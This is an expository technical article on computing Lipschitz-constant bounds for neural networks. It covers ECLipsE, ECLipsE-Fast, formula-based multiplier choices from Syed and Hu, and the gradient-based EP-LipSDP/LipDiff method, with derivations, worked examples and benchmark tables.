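The small program always has a feasible point. If Λ_i = (2/‖G_i‖) I, then every eigenvalue of M_i is at least 2/‖G_i‖ − 1/‖G_i‖ = 1/‖G_i‖, so any c below 1/(‖G_i‖·‖W_{i+1}‖²) satisfies the constraint. M_i has only positive eigenvalues, so the next step can invert it, and the same argument applies at each layer up to the output.

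This also shows that ECLipsE is never looser than the product bound. The optimal c is at least as large as the limit just given, so ‖G_{i+1}‖ ≤ ‖G_i‖·‖W_{i+1}‖². Since ‖G_1‖ = ‖W_1‖², repeating this step gives √‖G_l‖ ≤ ‖W_1‖·…·‖W_l‖.

An inaccurate solver can loosen the bound but does not necessarily invalidate it. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* proves that multipliers give a feasible point of LipSDP if they are invertible and every M_i has only positive eigenvalues, regardless of how they were found.

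Xu and Sivaranjani also describe the small program geometrically. They draw M_i/c and W_{i+1}^T W_{i+1} as two ellipsoids with the same centre, the second inside the first. Raising c shrinks the outer ellipsoid until it touches the inner one. Changing Λ_i changes the outer ellipsoid's shape, and the best Λ_i lets it shrink the furthest. They define each ellipsoid as the image of the unit ball under the matrix. The picture matches the constraint only if the matrix's square root is used instead, but this does not affect the algebra.

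The recursion and the small SDP assume only that the activation's slope is at least 0. This holds for activations such as the leaky ReLU, whose slope is always positive, so the Lipschitz bound is valid but ignores the positive lower limit. Kuang and colleagues show that with a lower slope α > 0 and an upper slope β, the matrix to invert becomes M_{i−1} + αβ W_i^T Λ_i W_i. This matrix contains the unknown Λ_i, so the small SDP above no longer applies directly. Xu and Sivaranjani's later method, ECLipsE-Gen, handles such slopes.

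### Where the tightness goes

The decomposition into small tests is exact, so the only loss comes from choosing the multipliers one layer at a time. The program for layer i includes W_{i+1} but none of the later weights, so the choice that minimizes ‖G_{i+1}‖ may not minimize ‖G_l‖.

A network with one input and two hidden layers of two neurons shows the effect. Let

W_1 = (1, 1)^T, W_2 = I, W_3 = (1, 0).

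With zero biases, the output is φ(φ(x)), and the second neuron of each layer does not affect it. The true constant for the ReLU is 1. LipSDP-Neuron finds this value by setting the multipliers of those two neurons to 0.

The small program for the first layer does not contain W_3, so it treats the two neurons alike. Its only solution sets both multipliers to 1, which gives

```
G_2 = [ 1.5   0.5 ]
      [ 0.5   1.5 ]
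```

with norm 2. Only the first diagonal entry matters for the output, and the best that the second layer can then achieve is a bound of √1.5, about 1.22. Moving the first layer's multipliers towards 2 and 0 would have brought that entry down to 1, but ‖G_2‖ would have grown without limit. The product bound here is √2, about 1.41, so ECLipsE closes a little under half of the gap to LipSDP-Neuron.

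The last hidden layer has no such conflict, because the next weight matrix is the output matrix and the small program minimizes the final bound itself. ECLipsE therefore solves LipSDP-Neuron exactly for a network with one hidden layer. With more layers, the best choice in each layer depends on the choices in the others. Xu and Sivaranjani call the resulting loss unavoidable but minor. They don't prove a limit on its size, so the evidence that it is minor comes from experiments.

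### The benchmark

Xu and Sivaranjani generated 40 random ReLU networks, one for each combination of eight depths (2 to 100 layers, including the output layer) and five widths (20 to 100 neurons per layer). Every network has four inputs and one output. They drew the weights from a normal distribution and rescaled each weight matrix to a norm chosen at random between 0.4 and 1.8, so that the Lipschitz constants would not be extremely large or small. ECLipsE, LipSDP-Neuron, LipSDP-Layer and CP-Lip ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. LipDiff, a first-order method, ran on a server with two GPUs and 512 GB of memory. Each method had a time limit of 15 minutes per network.

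The table compares ECLipsE with LipSDP-Neuron on some of these networks.

| Layers | Neurons per layer | ECLipsE, normalized bound | LipSDP-Neuron, normalized bound | ECLipsE, seconds | LipSDP-Neuron, seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 0.6229 | 0.6193 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.7652 | 0.7648 | 28.5 | 303.4 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.3818 | 0.3793 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.5269 | 0.5254 | 28.0 | 498.8 |
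| 50 | 80 | 0.6699 | – | 82.5 | over limit |
| 100 | 80 | 0.5571 | – | 157.3 | over limit |
| 100 | 100 | 0.6060 | – | 188.5 | over limit |

ECLipsE finished on all 40 networks, taking just over 3 minutes on the slowest, while LipSDP-Neuron finished on 27. Where both finished, ECLipsE's bound is at most about 1% larger. The gap tends to grow with depth and shrink with width. At 20 neurons per layer, it rises from 0.2% with 5 layers to about 1% with 75. At 20 layers, it falls from 0.6% with 20 neurons per layer to 0.05% with 80.

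These results support calling the loss minor, at least for random networks with one output. The loss is still unknown for the largest networks in the benchmark, which have no LipSDP-Neuron bound to compare with. There is also less evidence for trained networks. Xu and Sivaranjani tested four 3-layer MNIST classifiers with 100 to 400 neurons per layer and report very similar bounds from all the methods, but with only two hidden layers, a greedy choice has few chances to loosen the bound.

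A later comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that the loss can matter more in an application. They bounded the gain of feedback systems, meaning how strongly the system can amplify a disturbance. One of their tests represents the network only by its Lipschitz bound, so a tighter bound gives a lower gain. They ran this test with ECLipsE and with EP-LipSDP, a reformulation of LipSDP that has the same optimum. On networks with 20 to 100 layers of 50 neurons, the gains were 3% to 15% higher with ECLipsE than with EP-LipSDP. For a spacecraft docking controller with a trained network, the gain was 1.96 with ECLipsE and 1.79 with EP-LipSDP. The gain depends nonlinearly on the Lipschitz bound, so these percentages are not the differences between the bounds themselves, but they show that the difference is not always negligible.

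### Why width remains the obstacle

For a network with n hidden layers of m neurons, ECLipsE solves n small SDPs, each with about 2m rows and m unknowns. Each SDP takes O(m⁴) operations by the same estimate that gives O(n⁴m⁴) for LipSDP, so ECLipsE takes O(nm⁴) in total. Solving layer by layer removes a factor of n³ but does not change the dependence on width.

The timings agree with the estimate for depth. At 80 neurons per layer, going from 20 to 100 layers, a fivefold increase, raised the time a little more than fivefold, from 28 to 157 seconds. Each step needs only the previous matrix M_{i−1} and two weight matrices, so memory use does not grow with depth, but the steps must run one after another. In a test by Wang and colleagues with 5,000 layers of 50 neurons, ECLipsE took more than an hour on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, and EP-LipSDP ran out of memory.

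Width is a different matter. In their conference slides, Xu and Sivaranjani describe the running time as linear in both depth and width. This is roughly right up to 100 neurons per layer, where fixed overheads probably hide the steeper growth. Their own tests on wider networks contradict it. These networks had 50 layers, and the time limit was 30 minutes:

| Neurons per layer | ECLipsE, normalized bound | Split LipSDP-Neuron, normalized bound | ECLipsE, seconds | Split LipSDP-Neuron, seconds |
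| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 0.7437 | 0.7582 | 388 | 451 |
| 200 | 0.7735 | 0.7852 | 1,387 | 1,378 |
| 300 | – | – | over limit | over limit |

From 150 to 200 neurons, the running time of ECLipsE grew by a factor of 3.6, slightly more than if it scaled with the fourth power of the width. With fourth-power scaling, the 300-neuron network would take about two hours.

The comparison method in this table is LipSDP-Neuron on a network cut into pieces, with a "splitting size" of 5. The paper uses this term for the size of each piece but also mentions "5 sub-networks", so it is unclear whether 5 is the number of layers per piece or the number of pieces. The running times fit 5-layer pieces better, assuming the computer processed the pieces one after another. For wide networks, ECLipsE improves on splitting mainly in tightness. Its bounds are 1.5% to 2% tighter, as one would expect from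 a method that passes a whole matrix across each layer, but it is no faster at 200 neurons, and both methods fail at 300.

The choice of solver also greatly affects the running time. In Kuang and colleagues' test, ECLipsE took almost five minutes on an MNIST network with only two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The benchmark run at that width averaged about 2 seconds per hidden layer. Kuang and colleagues used the open-source solver SCS with a strict tolerance of 10⁻⁹ and up to 200,000 iterations, which may explain much of the difference.

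A faster solver would not change how quickly the solving time grows with width. In the benchmark, one layer of 200 neurons took about 28 seconds. By the fourth-power rule, a layer of 1,000 neurons would take about five hours, and 50 such layers about ten days. The small SDP is the obstacle, and Xu and Sivaranjani's second algorithm, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces it with a formula.

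## Can the layer-by-layer bound be written as a formula?

A formula can replace the small SDP at each layer. It bounds the Lipschitz constant of a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in about 16 seconds on a laptop. The bound is always valid and never exceeds the product bound, though for that network it is only about 9% lower.

ECLipsE spends most of its time searching for the best multipliers for each layer. But any positive multipliers give a valid bound if every M_i has only positive eigenvalues, so an algorithm can skip the search and use a formula that guarantees this condition. ECLipsE-Fast, the second algorithm of Xu and Sivaranjani, uses such a formula with one multiplier per layer.

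### Deriving the formula

With Λ_i = λ_i I, the layer recursion becomes

M_i = λ_i I − ¼ λ_i² G_i.

M_i then has the same eigenvectors as G_i, and an eigenvalue g of G_i corresponds to the eigenvalue λ_i − ¼ λ_i² g of M_i. The largest eigenvalue of G_i is ‖G_i‖, so the smallest eigenvalue of M_i is

λ_i − ¼ λ_i² ‖G_i‖.

As a function of λ_i, this is a parabola that is positive between 0 and 4/‖G_i‖. It peaks halfway, at

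λ_i = 2/‖G_i‖,

where the smallest eigenvalue of M_i equals 1/‖G_i‖.

The recursion passes on the ellipsoid v^T M_i v ≤ 1. The smallest eigenvalue of M_i determines the ellipsoid's longest half-axis, so the formula makes that half-axis as short as a single multiplier allows. ECLipsE shapes the ellipsoid to suit the next weight matrix, W_{i+1}, while ECLipsE-Fast does not use that matrix and therefore needs no optimization.

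The whole algorithm fits in a few lines:

```
M = I
for i = 1, ..., l-1:
    G = W_i M^{-1} W_i^T
    λ = 2 / ‖G‖
    M = λ I − ¼ λ² G
bound = square root of ‖W_l M^{-1} W_l^T‖
```

The example network f(x) = φ(2x_1) + 2φ(x_2) has W_1 = diag(2, 1) and W_2 = (1, 2). The steps are:

- G_1 = diag(4, 1), so ‖G_1‖ = 4 and λ_1 = 0.5.
- M_1 = 0.5 I − 0.0625 G_1 = diag(0.25, 0.4375).
- G_2 = 1/0.25 + 4/0.4375 ≈ 13.14, so the bound is about 3.625.

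This is between LipSDP-Layer's 3.418 and the product bound of 4.472. LipSDP-Neuron and ECLipsE both give the true constant, 2.828. For an input change of length 1, ECLipsE-Fast correctly bounds the change in the first neuron's output at 2. It bounds the change in the second neuron's output at 1/√0.4375, about 1.51, although the true maximum is 1. The output weight of 2 then magnifies this error.

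### How much the formula can gain

With λ_i = 2/‖G_i‖, an eigenvalue g of G_i gives M_i the eigenvalue

2/‖G_i‖ − g/‖G_i‖².

Since g lies between 0 and ‖G_i‖, every eigenvalue of M_i lies between 1/‖G_i‖ and 2/‖G_i‖. The eigenvalues of M_i^{-1} therefore lie between ½‖G_i‖ and ‖G_i‖, which gives

½ ‖G_i‖·‖W_{i+1}‖² ≤ ‖G_{i+1}‖ ≤ ‖G_i‖·‖W_{i+1}‖².

The recursion starts from ‖G_1‖ = ‖W_1‖² and ends with a square root. Applying the right-hand inequality at every layer shows that ECLipsE-Fast never exceeds the product bound, and applying the left-hand one shows that each hidden layer can improve on that bound by a factor of at most √2. For the example network, the result therefore cannot fall below 4.472/√2 ≈ 3.162, so the formula cannot reach the true constant.

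The network g(x) = φ(x + b_1) − φ(x + b_2) attains the √2 limit. Its product bound is 2, and LipSDP gives 1. Every entry of G_1 is 1, so ‖G_1‖ = 2 and λ_1 = 1. The output weights (1, −1) are an eigenvector of G_1 with eigenvalue 0, and M_1 has its largest possible eigenvalue in that direction, so G_2 = 2 and the bound is √2. A single multiplier close to 2 would bring the bound close to 1, but choosing it requires the output weights, which the formula does not use when it sets λ_1.

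In the published proof, Xu and Sivaranjani mistakenly write that M_i equals I/‖G_i‖ under their formula. In general, M_i is at least that large, with equality when all eigenvalues of G_i are the same. Their conclusion still holds because it needs only positive eigenvalues. But if the equality were true for every layer, ECLipsE-Fast would always return the product bound, because its improvement over that bound comes entirely from the eigenvalues of M_i above 1/‖G_i‖.

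### Comparison with LipSDP-Layer

LipSDP-Layer also uses one multiplier per layer but optimizes all of them together, so ECLipsE-Fast can never give a tighter bound. The table compares their normalized bounds on the random networks of the ECLipsE benchmark. The ECLipsE column gives the bounds obtained with a separate multiplier for each neuron.

| Layers | Neurons per layer | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast, seconds | LipSDP-Layer, seconds |
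| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.765 | 0.05 | 125 |
| 30 | 80 | 0.864 | 0.861 | 0.738 | 0.06 | 393 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.621 | 0.619 | 0.382 | 0.006 | 24 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.735 | 0.730 | 0.527 | 0.04 | 216 |
| 50 | 60 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.650 | 0.06 | 692 |

ECLipsE-Fast, which replaces the joint optimization with a formula, is thousands of times faster than LipSDP-Layer on these networks, and its bound is less than 1% larger. Most of the looseness comes from using one multiplier per layer, and the bound is loosest in deep, narrow networks. With 50 layers of 20 neurons, the ECLipsE-Fast bound is 63% larger than the ECLipsE bound.

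### Cost and width

Each step solves linear systems with M_{i−1}, multiplies by W_i and computes a norm. With m neurons per layer, each of these takes O(m³) arithmetic operations, so n hidden layers take O(nm³), compared with O(nm⁴) for ECLipsE. Xu and Sivaranjani argue that O(nm³) is the best one can expect from a method that treats each layer's weights as a whole. The algorithm also needs little memory because it holds only a few matrices at a time, each about 8 MB for layers of 1,000 neurons.

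They also compared ECLipsE-Fast with split LipSDP-Layer on the wider 50-layer networks, again with a 30-minute limit.

| Neurons per layer | ECLipsE-Fast, normalized bound | Split LipSDP-Layer, normalized bound | ECLipsE-Fast, seconds | Split LipSDP-Layer, seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 0.868 | 0.873 | 0.4 | 93 |
| 200 | 0.884 | 0.888 | 0.6 | 210 |
| 300 | 0.897 | 0.899 | 1.3 | 612 |
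| 400 | 0.900 | – | 2.7 | over limit |
| 500 | 0.904 | – | 3.7 | over limit |
| 1,000 | 0.912 | – | 15.6 | over limit |

ECLipsE-Fast gave tighter bounds and ran faster than the split method at every width where both finished. From 500 to 1,000 neurons, its running time grew by a factor of about 4, rather than the 8 predicted by the cubic estimate, probably because large matrix operations use the processor more efficiently.

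But the gain over the product bound is small. The normalized bound of 0.912 at 1,000 neurons is an average improvement of less than 0.2% per hidden layer, while the √2 limit would allow 29%. ECLipsE reached 0.773 at 200 neurons, the widest of these networks that it finished, so the formula loses much of the available tightness on wider networks, where it is the only one of these methods that still runs.

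For very large layers, power iteration can estimate ‖G_i‖ from repeated matrix-vector products, without forming the inverse of M_{i−1}. The estimate approaches the norm from below. A slight underestimate is harmless in a hidden layer because λ_i only has to stay below 4/‖G_i‖, but underestimating the final norm at the output may make the upper bound invalid.

### Activations with other slopes

ECLipsE-Fast assumes slopes in [0,1]. In their later paper, Xu and Sivaranjani extend the formula to activations whose slope interval [α, β] can differ from neuron to neuron, provided that α and β never have opposite signs. They call this version ECLipsE-Gen-CF, for closed form. It first widens each interval until one end is 0, so that [0.1, 1] becomes [0, 1]. A diagonal matrix S then holds the remaining nonzero ends, and the multiplier is

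λ_i = 2/‖S G_i S‖.

S G_i S also replaces G_i in the recursion. For a sigmoid, whose slope lies in [0, ¼], S is ¼I, and the bound is smaller by a factor of 4 per hidden layer than with the interval [0,1]. For a leaky ReLU with slopes between 0.1 and 1, the formula does not improve on ECLipsE-Fast, because widening the interval discards the positive lower bound on the slope.

### Other formulas for the multipliers

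The choice λ_i = 2/‖G_i‖ is only one of many that keep M_i positive. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, by Usman Syed and Bin Hu, describes a larger family. If all diagonal entries of Λ_i are positive, multiplying M_i by Λ_i^{-1} on both sides gives

Λ_i^{-1} − ¼ G_i,

which has only positive eigenvalues exactly when M_i does. The task at each layer is therefore to find a diagonal matrix that exceeds ¼ G_i. Any such matrix, at every layer, leads to a feasible point of LipSDP and so to a valid bound √‖G_l‖.

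Syed and Hu propose four ways to find one. They scale the LipSDP matrix differently, which makes their multipliers half as large as those used here, so the formulas below include an extra factor of 2. Λ_i(j,j) is the multiplier of neuron j, G_i(j,k) is an entry of G_i, and c is a number the user chooses.

ECLipsE-SN uses the spectral norm, which is another name for the operator norm ‖G_i‖:

Λ_i(j,j) = 2c/‖G_i‖, with 0 < c < 2.

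Setting c = 1 gives ECLipsE-Fast. For any c in the allowed range, the smallest eigenvalue of M_i is c(2 − c)/‖G_i‖, and the eigenvalue in a direction where G_i vanishes is 2c/‖G_i‖. Raising c above 1 therefore loosens the bound in the direction where G_i is largest and tightens it where G_i is small. Whether this helps depends on which directions the next weight matrix amplifies, so c = 1 is not always best.

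With a separate c for each layer, ECLipsE-SN covers every choice of one multiplier per layer that keeps the matrices M_i positive, so at best it matches LipSDP-Layer. On the example network, setting c ≈ 1.38 lowers the bound from 3.625 to 3.418, the same as LipSDP-Layer's.

ECLipsE-GC gives each neuron its own multiplier, based on the sum of the absolute values in its row of G_i:

Λ_i(j,j) = 2c / Σ_k |G_i(j,k)|, with 0 < c < 2.

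The formula relies on the Gershgorin circle theorem, which implies that a symmetric matrix has only positive eigenvalues if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The formula makes Λ_i^{-1} large enough for Λ_i^{-1} − ¼ G_i to meet this condition. If a row of G_i is entirely zero, any positive multiplier works for that row.

On the example network, the row sums of G_1 are 4 and 1. With c = 1, the multipliers are ½ and 2, the same values that LipSDP-Neuron finds, so the bound is exactly √8. The values match because G_1 is diagonal, so each row sum includes only that neuron's own entry.

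ECLipsE-GCS is a scaled version that weights the entries of each row with positive numbers q_k:

Λ_i(j,j) = 2c q_j / Σ_k q_k |G_i(j,k)|, with 0 < c < 2.

The same theorem applies because rescaling the coordinates does not change the eigenvalues. Any positive weights are valid, and Syed and Hu use the diagonal entries of G_i, replacing zeros with a small positive number.

ECLipsE-Shift treats the diagonal of G_i separately from the rest. Write D_i for the diagonal part of G_i. With the shift that the paper recommends, the formula is

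Λ_i(j,j) = 4 / (G_i(j,j) + c‖G_i − D_i‖), with c > 1.

Subtracting the diagonal first means the norm has to cover only the interactions between neurons. But if G_i is diagonal, as it is in the example network, then ‖G_i − D_i‖ is 0, the multipliers become 4/G_i(j,j), and M_i is the zero matrix, so the recursion cannot continue. A different shift avoids this. With no shift at all, the rule reduces to ECLipsE-SN.

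### Why several bounds are better than one

None of these formulas is always the tightest. Some can even exceed the product bound, as a network with W_1 = (4, 1)^T and W_2 = (1, 0) shows. With zero biases it computes φ(4x), so its true constant is 4, and its second neuron does not affect the output. With c = 1 in the first three formulas, the bounds are:

| Method | Bound |
| --- | --- |
| ECLipsE-GCS | 4.016 |
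| ECLipsE-SN, same as ECLipsE-Fast | 4.062 |
| Product bound | 4.123 |
| ECLipsE-GC | 4.243 |

Tuning c lowers the ECLipsE-GC bound only to about 4.236, still above the product bound.

A user can compute all the bounds and report the smallest, which is valid because L is no larger than any of them. The user can also search over c, since every permitted value gives a proven bound. Including ECLipsE-Fast in the comparison ensures that the minimum never exceeds the product bound. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of formulas and values of c tried.

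The formulas can also be combined within one calculation. The condition on Λ_i^{-1} is linear, so if two formulas give valid choices of Λ_i^{-1} for the same G_i, any weighted average of them is also valid. An algorithm could also use a different formula in each layer. Syed and Hu tested the simplest scheme, using one formula and one value of c throughout the network in each run.

### Measured gains on trained networks

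The first experiment used the four 3-layer MNIST classifiers from the ECLipsE paper, with c set to 1.3 for ECLipsE-SN, 1.99 for ECLipsE-GC and ECLipsE-GCS, and 1.7 for ECLipsE-Shift. The table gives the unnormalized Lipschitz bounds for each number of neurons per layer.

| Method | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 300 neurons | 400 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 18.79 | 19.66 | 19.50 | 19.92 |
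| ECLipsE-Shift | 17.32 | 19.04 | 18.44 | 18.92 |
| ECLipsE-SN | 17.40 | 19.29 | 18.75 | 19.04 |
| ECLipsE-GCS | 17.71 | 19.28 | 19.20 | 19.92 |
| ECLipsE-GC | 18.23 | 20.58 | 20.82 | 21.38 |

ECLipsE-Shift gave the tightest bound on all four networks, 3% to 8% below ECLipsE-Fast. ECLipsE-GC was looser than ECLipsE-Fast on three of them.

The ECLipsE-SN results also show that the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and LipSDP-Layer can be larger than it was on the random networks, where it was below 1%. LipSDP-Layer is at least as tight as ECLipsE-SN, so its bound for the 100-neuron classifier is at most 17.40. The ECLipsE-Fast bound is therefore at least 8% larger than LipSDP-Layer's on this network, and at least 2% to 5% larger on the other three.

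The two Gershgorin formulas use c = 1.99, just below the limit of 2. Staying below this limit is sufficient by the Gershgorin argument but not necessary, so larger values might have given tighter bounds. A program could test a larger c by checking directly that M_i has only positive eigenvalues.

### Measured gains on deep random networks

Syed and Hu also generated random networks with the ECLipsE benchmark code. Their ECLipsE-Fast bounds match the original ones to every printed digit, so the networks appear to be the same. ECLipsE-GC, with c = 1, can therefore be compared with the earlier product and ECLipsE bounds. All the networks in the table have 100 neurons per layer.

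| Layers | Product bound | ECLipsE-Fast | ECLipsE-GC | ECLipsE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.346 | 0.310 | 0.30 | 0.276 |
| 30 | 2.521 | 2.204 | 2.11 | 1.904 |
| 50 | 46.47 | 39.53 | 37.43 | 33.26 |
| 75 | 6.933 | 5.633 | 5.21 | 4.524 |
| 100 | 95.26 | 74.57 | 67.64 | 57.73 |

ECLipsE-GC's bound was about 3% lower than ECLipsE-Fast's at 20 layers and 9% lower at 100 layers. From 30 layers up, it closed between 31% and 41% of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE. On the 30-layer network, its bound was below LipSDP-Layer's bound of 2.197. A formula with one multiplier per neuron can therefore give a tighter bound than the best possible choice with one multiplier per layer.

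A second test used networks with 100 layers and between 80 and 160 neurons per layer. ECLipsE-GC again gave the tightest bounds at every width, improving on ECLipsE-Fast by about 8% at 120 and 140 neurons. ECLipsE-Shift, with c = 2, gave almost the same bounds as ECLipsE-Fast. ECLipsE-GCS was the loosest of the formulas. For 100 layers of 100 neurons, its bound was 91.33, only 4% below the product bound.

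Syed and Hu report that ECLipsE-SN gave larger bounds on these networks with c = 1.3, the value that had helped on MNIST. A poor choice of c does more damage in deeper networks. At c = 1.3, the smallest eigenvalue of M_i is 0.91/‖G_i‖, so the guarantee relative to the product bound weakens by a factor of 1/√0.91, about 1.05, per hidden layer. With 99 hidden layers, the computed bound could in principle reach 107 times the product bound.

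The two Gershgorin formulas also ran faster than ECLipsE-Fast, since they replace the norm of G_i with row sums. They are faster only by a constant factor, because they still need every entry of G_i, and computing those entries takes on the order of m³ steps.

Wang and colleagues later used the same formulas in their feedback tests, where a tighter Lipschitz bound gives a lower gain. For two synthetic systems with networks of 5,000 layers and 50 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-GC and ECLipsE-GCS gave the lowest gains, 7.61 and 10.29, compared with 10.61 and 11.48 for ECLipsE-SN. For a trained docking controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, ECLipsE-Shift gave the lowest gain of the formulas, 2.01, slightly above the 1.96 from ECLipsE.

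In both sets of experiments, ECLipsE-Shift did best on shallow trained networks, and ECLipsE-GC was best or tied for best among the formulas on very deep untrained networks. There are too few cases to establish a rule, particularly since neither set includes a deep trained network. The formulas are fast enough that a user can try all of them instead of relying on this pattern.

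## Can gradient methods solve the whole program for image classifiers?

Gradient methods can scale LipSDP to image classifiers with about 20,000 neurons, where they have given bounds less than half the product bound. They optimize the multipliers of all layers together, which avoids the looser bounds that come from fixing them one layer at a time. But the bound is guaranteed only if the user computes the largest eigenvalue of a very large matrix exactly or bounds it from above. Published results for deep random networks also conflict.

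A gradient method avoids the large system of equations that an interior-point solver stores, but it has no simple way to enforce a constraint on eigenvalues. In their 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty for violating it. They call this reformulation EP-LipSDP (EP stands for exact penalty), and their program LipDiff minimizes the resulting objective.

### From a constraint to a penalty

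Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output. As before, s = W_1 Δx is the difference that enters the activations and t is the difference that comes out. Scaling all the differences by the same factor preserves the slope inequalities, so it is enough to consider input changes of length at most 1. The maximum of W_2 t, subject to

t_i² − s_i t_i ≤ 0 for every neuron i, and ‖Δx‖² ≤ 1,

is therefore an upper bound on L.

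This quadratic problem is not convex. Its standard relaxation stacks 1, Δx and t in a vector w and replaces w w^T with any matrix X ⪰ 0 that satisfies the same constraints. These constraints are linear in the entries of X. LipSDP is the dual of this relaxation, in a different scaling.

To know how large the penalty must be, one needs a limit on the trace of X, the sum of its diagonal entries. For X = w w^T, the trace is ‖w‖². The constraints imply a limit but do not state one, so Wang and colleagues add a constraint for each neuron. Since t_i lies between 0 and s_i, and |s_i| is at most the length of row i of W_1,

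t_i² ≤ a_i,

where a_i is the squared length of that row. These constraints are redundant. They follow from the others even in the relaxed problem, so adding them does not change its optimum. They give

‖w‖² = 1 + ‖Δx‖² + ‖t‖² ≤ 2 + Σ_i a_i = ρ.

The example network f(x) = φ(2x_1) + 2φ(x_2) has rows of length 2 and 1, so ρ = 2 + 4 + 1 = 7.

In the dual problem, each constraint has a nonnegative unknown: γ for the length of the input change, τ_i for the slope inequality of neuron i, and μ_i for the redundant limit. Together with a number ζ, they define a symmetric matrix C by

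w^T C w = 2W_2 t − ζ + γ(1 − ‖Δx‖²) + 2 Σ_i τ_i (s_i t_i − t_i²) + Σ_i μ_i (a_i − t_i²).

For differences that the network can produce, the last three terms are zero or positive. If C has no positive eigenvalues, the left side is at most 0, and so W_2 t ≤ ζ/2. EP-LipSDP drops this eigenvalue condition and minimizes

J = ζ + ρ·max(0, η),

where η is the largest eigenvalue of C. The bound on L is J/2.

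### Why the penalty does not change the optimum

Even a point that violates the eigenvalue condition gives a valid bound, because the penalty ηρ covers the largest error that the violation could cause. If η is positive, then w^T C w ≤ η‖w‖² ≤ ηρ for every w that the network can produce. Hence 2W_2 t − ζ ≤ ηρ, so W_2 t ≤ J/2.

It remains to check that the minimum of J equals the LipSDP optimum. At a feasible point the penalty is zero, so the minimum of J is no higher. Wang and colleagues prove the other direction by repairing infeasible points. Suppose η > 0. Add η to γ and to every μ_i, and add ρη to ζ. The entry of C in the first row and column then changes by

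η + η Σ_i a_i − ρη = −η,

and every other diagonal entry also falls by η. The new matrix is C − ηI, which has no positive eigenvalues. The new point is feasible, and its ζ equals the old J. No infeasible point can therefore have a lower cost than the best feasible one.

In the example network, the steepest response comes from Δx = (1, 1)/√2, which gives t = (√2, 1/√2) and ‖w‖² = 4.5. Lowering ζ by a small amount δ from the LipSDP optimum, where J/2 = √8, raises η by at least δ/4.5. The penalty then grows by at least 7δ/4.5, about 1.56δ, so J rises. If the weight were below 4.5, the minimum of J/2 would fall below √8, the true constant. A weight of 7 is safe because it allows for both neurons reaching their individual maximums at once, which no input change of length 1 can cause.

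Every minimizer of J is feasible if the weight is larger than ρ. At exactly ρ, the minimum value of J is still correct, but some minimizers may violate the eigenvalue condition.

In deeper networks, a neuron in layer k changes by at most the length of its row in W_k times the product of the earlier layers' norms, ‖W_1‖·…·‖W_{k−1}‖. The weight ρ is 2 plus the sum of the squares of these limits over all hidden neurons. For a network with several outputs, the method bounds the squared length of the output change, so the bound on L is √J instead of J/2.

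### How LipDiff takes a step

The objective J is convex but has kinks, such as where two eigenvalues tie for the largest. Subgradient methods handle these by using any valid slope at a kink. *Linearly Convergent First-Order Algorithms for Semi-definite Programming* (2013) notes that, for a similar objective, computing the value and a subgradient requires only the largest eigenvalue and a corresponding eigenvector.

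The eigenvector also shows which multipliers to change. Its entries can be read as an input difference and a set of neuron differences s_i and t_i. The derivative of the eigenvalue η with respect to τ_i is 2(s_i t_i − t_i²). If the eigenvector violates the slope inequality of neuron i, this derivative is negative, so raising τ_i lowers η. LipDiff computes these derivatives by automatic differentiation and updates the unknowns with Adam, a standard optimizer for training neural networks.

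Each step of a gradient method is far less demanding than an interior-point step, but the method needs many more steps. It takes on the order of 1/ε² steps to come within ε of the optimum, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. An interior-point method needs on the order of log(1/ε) steps. Wang and colleagues argue that errors of 0.01 to 0.1 are usually acceptable for Lipschitz bounds. They ran 1,000 to 2,000 steps, periodically resetting the step size to between 0.04 and 0.06 and letting it decay to a tenth of that value after each reset.

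Three additions make the method practical for larger networks.

The first is the Lanczos algorithm, which estimates the largest eigenvalue of C. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by C, builds a small matrix from the results and uses that matrix's largest eigenvalue as the estimate. The matrix had 15 rows for the smallest network and 50 for the CIFAR-10 network.

Lanczos needs only products of C with vectors, so LipDiff can skip the zeros of C. On the CIFAR-10 network, this cut the running time from about 7 hours to 46 minutes. On the smallest network, the overhead outweighed the savings, and ordinary multiplication was more than twice as fast.

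The third addition is a starting point given by a formula. For one hidden layer, it sets

τ_i = ‖W_2‖/‖W_1‖, γ = ‖W_1‖·‖W_2‖, μ_i = 0 and ζ = 2‖W_1‖·‖W_2‖.

This point is feasible, and J/2 there equals the product bound. When scaled as in the layer recursion, the multipliers are λ_i = 2τ_i/γ = 2/‖W_1‖², the same as in ECLipsE-Fast. For the example network, the recursion therefore gives a bound of 3.625 with the same multipliers that give LipDiff its starting value of 4.472.

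### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues tested LipDiff on five classifiers and, for each, bounded the Lipschitz constant of a single class's score. They ran LipDiff on GPUs with 80 GB of memory each and LipSDP-Neuron with Mosek on CPUs, so the running times are not strictly comparable.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Product bound | LipSDP-Neuron | LipDiff, exact eigenvalues | LipDiff, Lanczos |
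| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 256 | 9.31 | 4.82 (55 s) | 4.86 (19 s) | 4.90 (29 s) |
| MNIST, one wide hidden layer | 512 | 9.27 | 4.87 (215 s) | 4.89 (42 s) | 4.93 (66 s) |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 1,024 | 17.29 | 7.43 (649 s) | 7.51 (129 s) | 7.76 (238 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,236 | 24.79 | out of memory | 13.08 (559 s) | 14.76 (179 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 19,456 | 35.45 | out of memory | 18.52 (10 h, limit) | 14.82 (46 min) |

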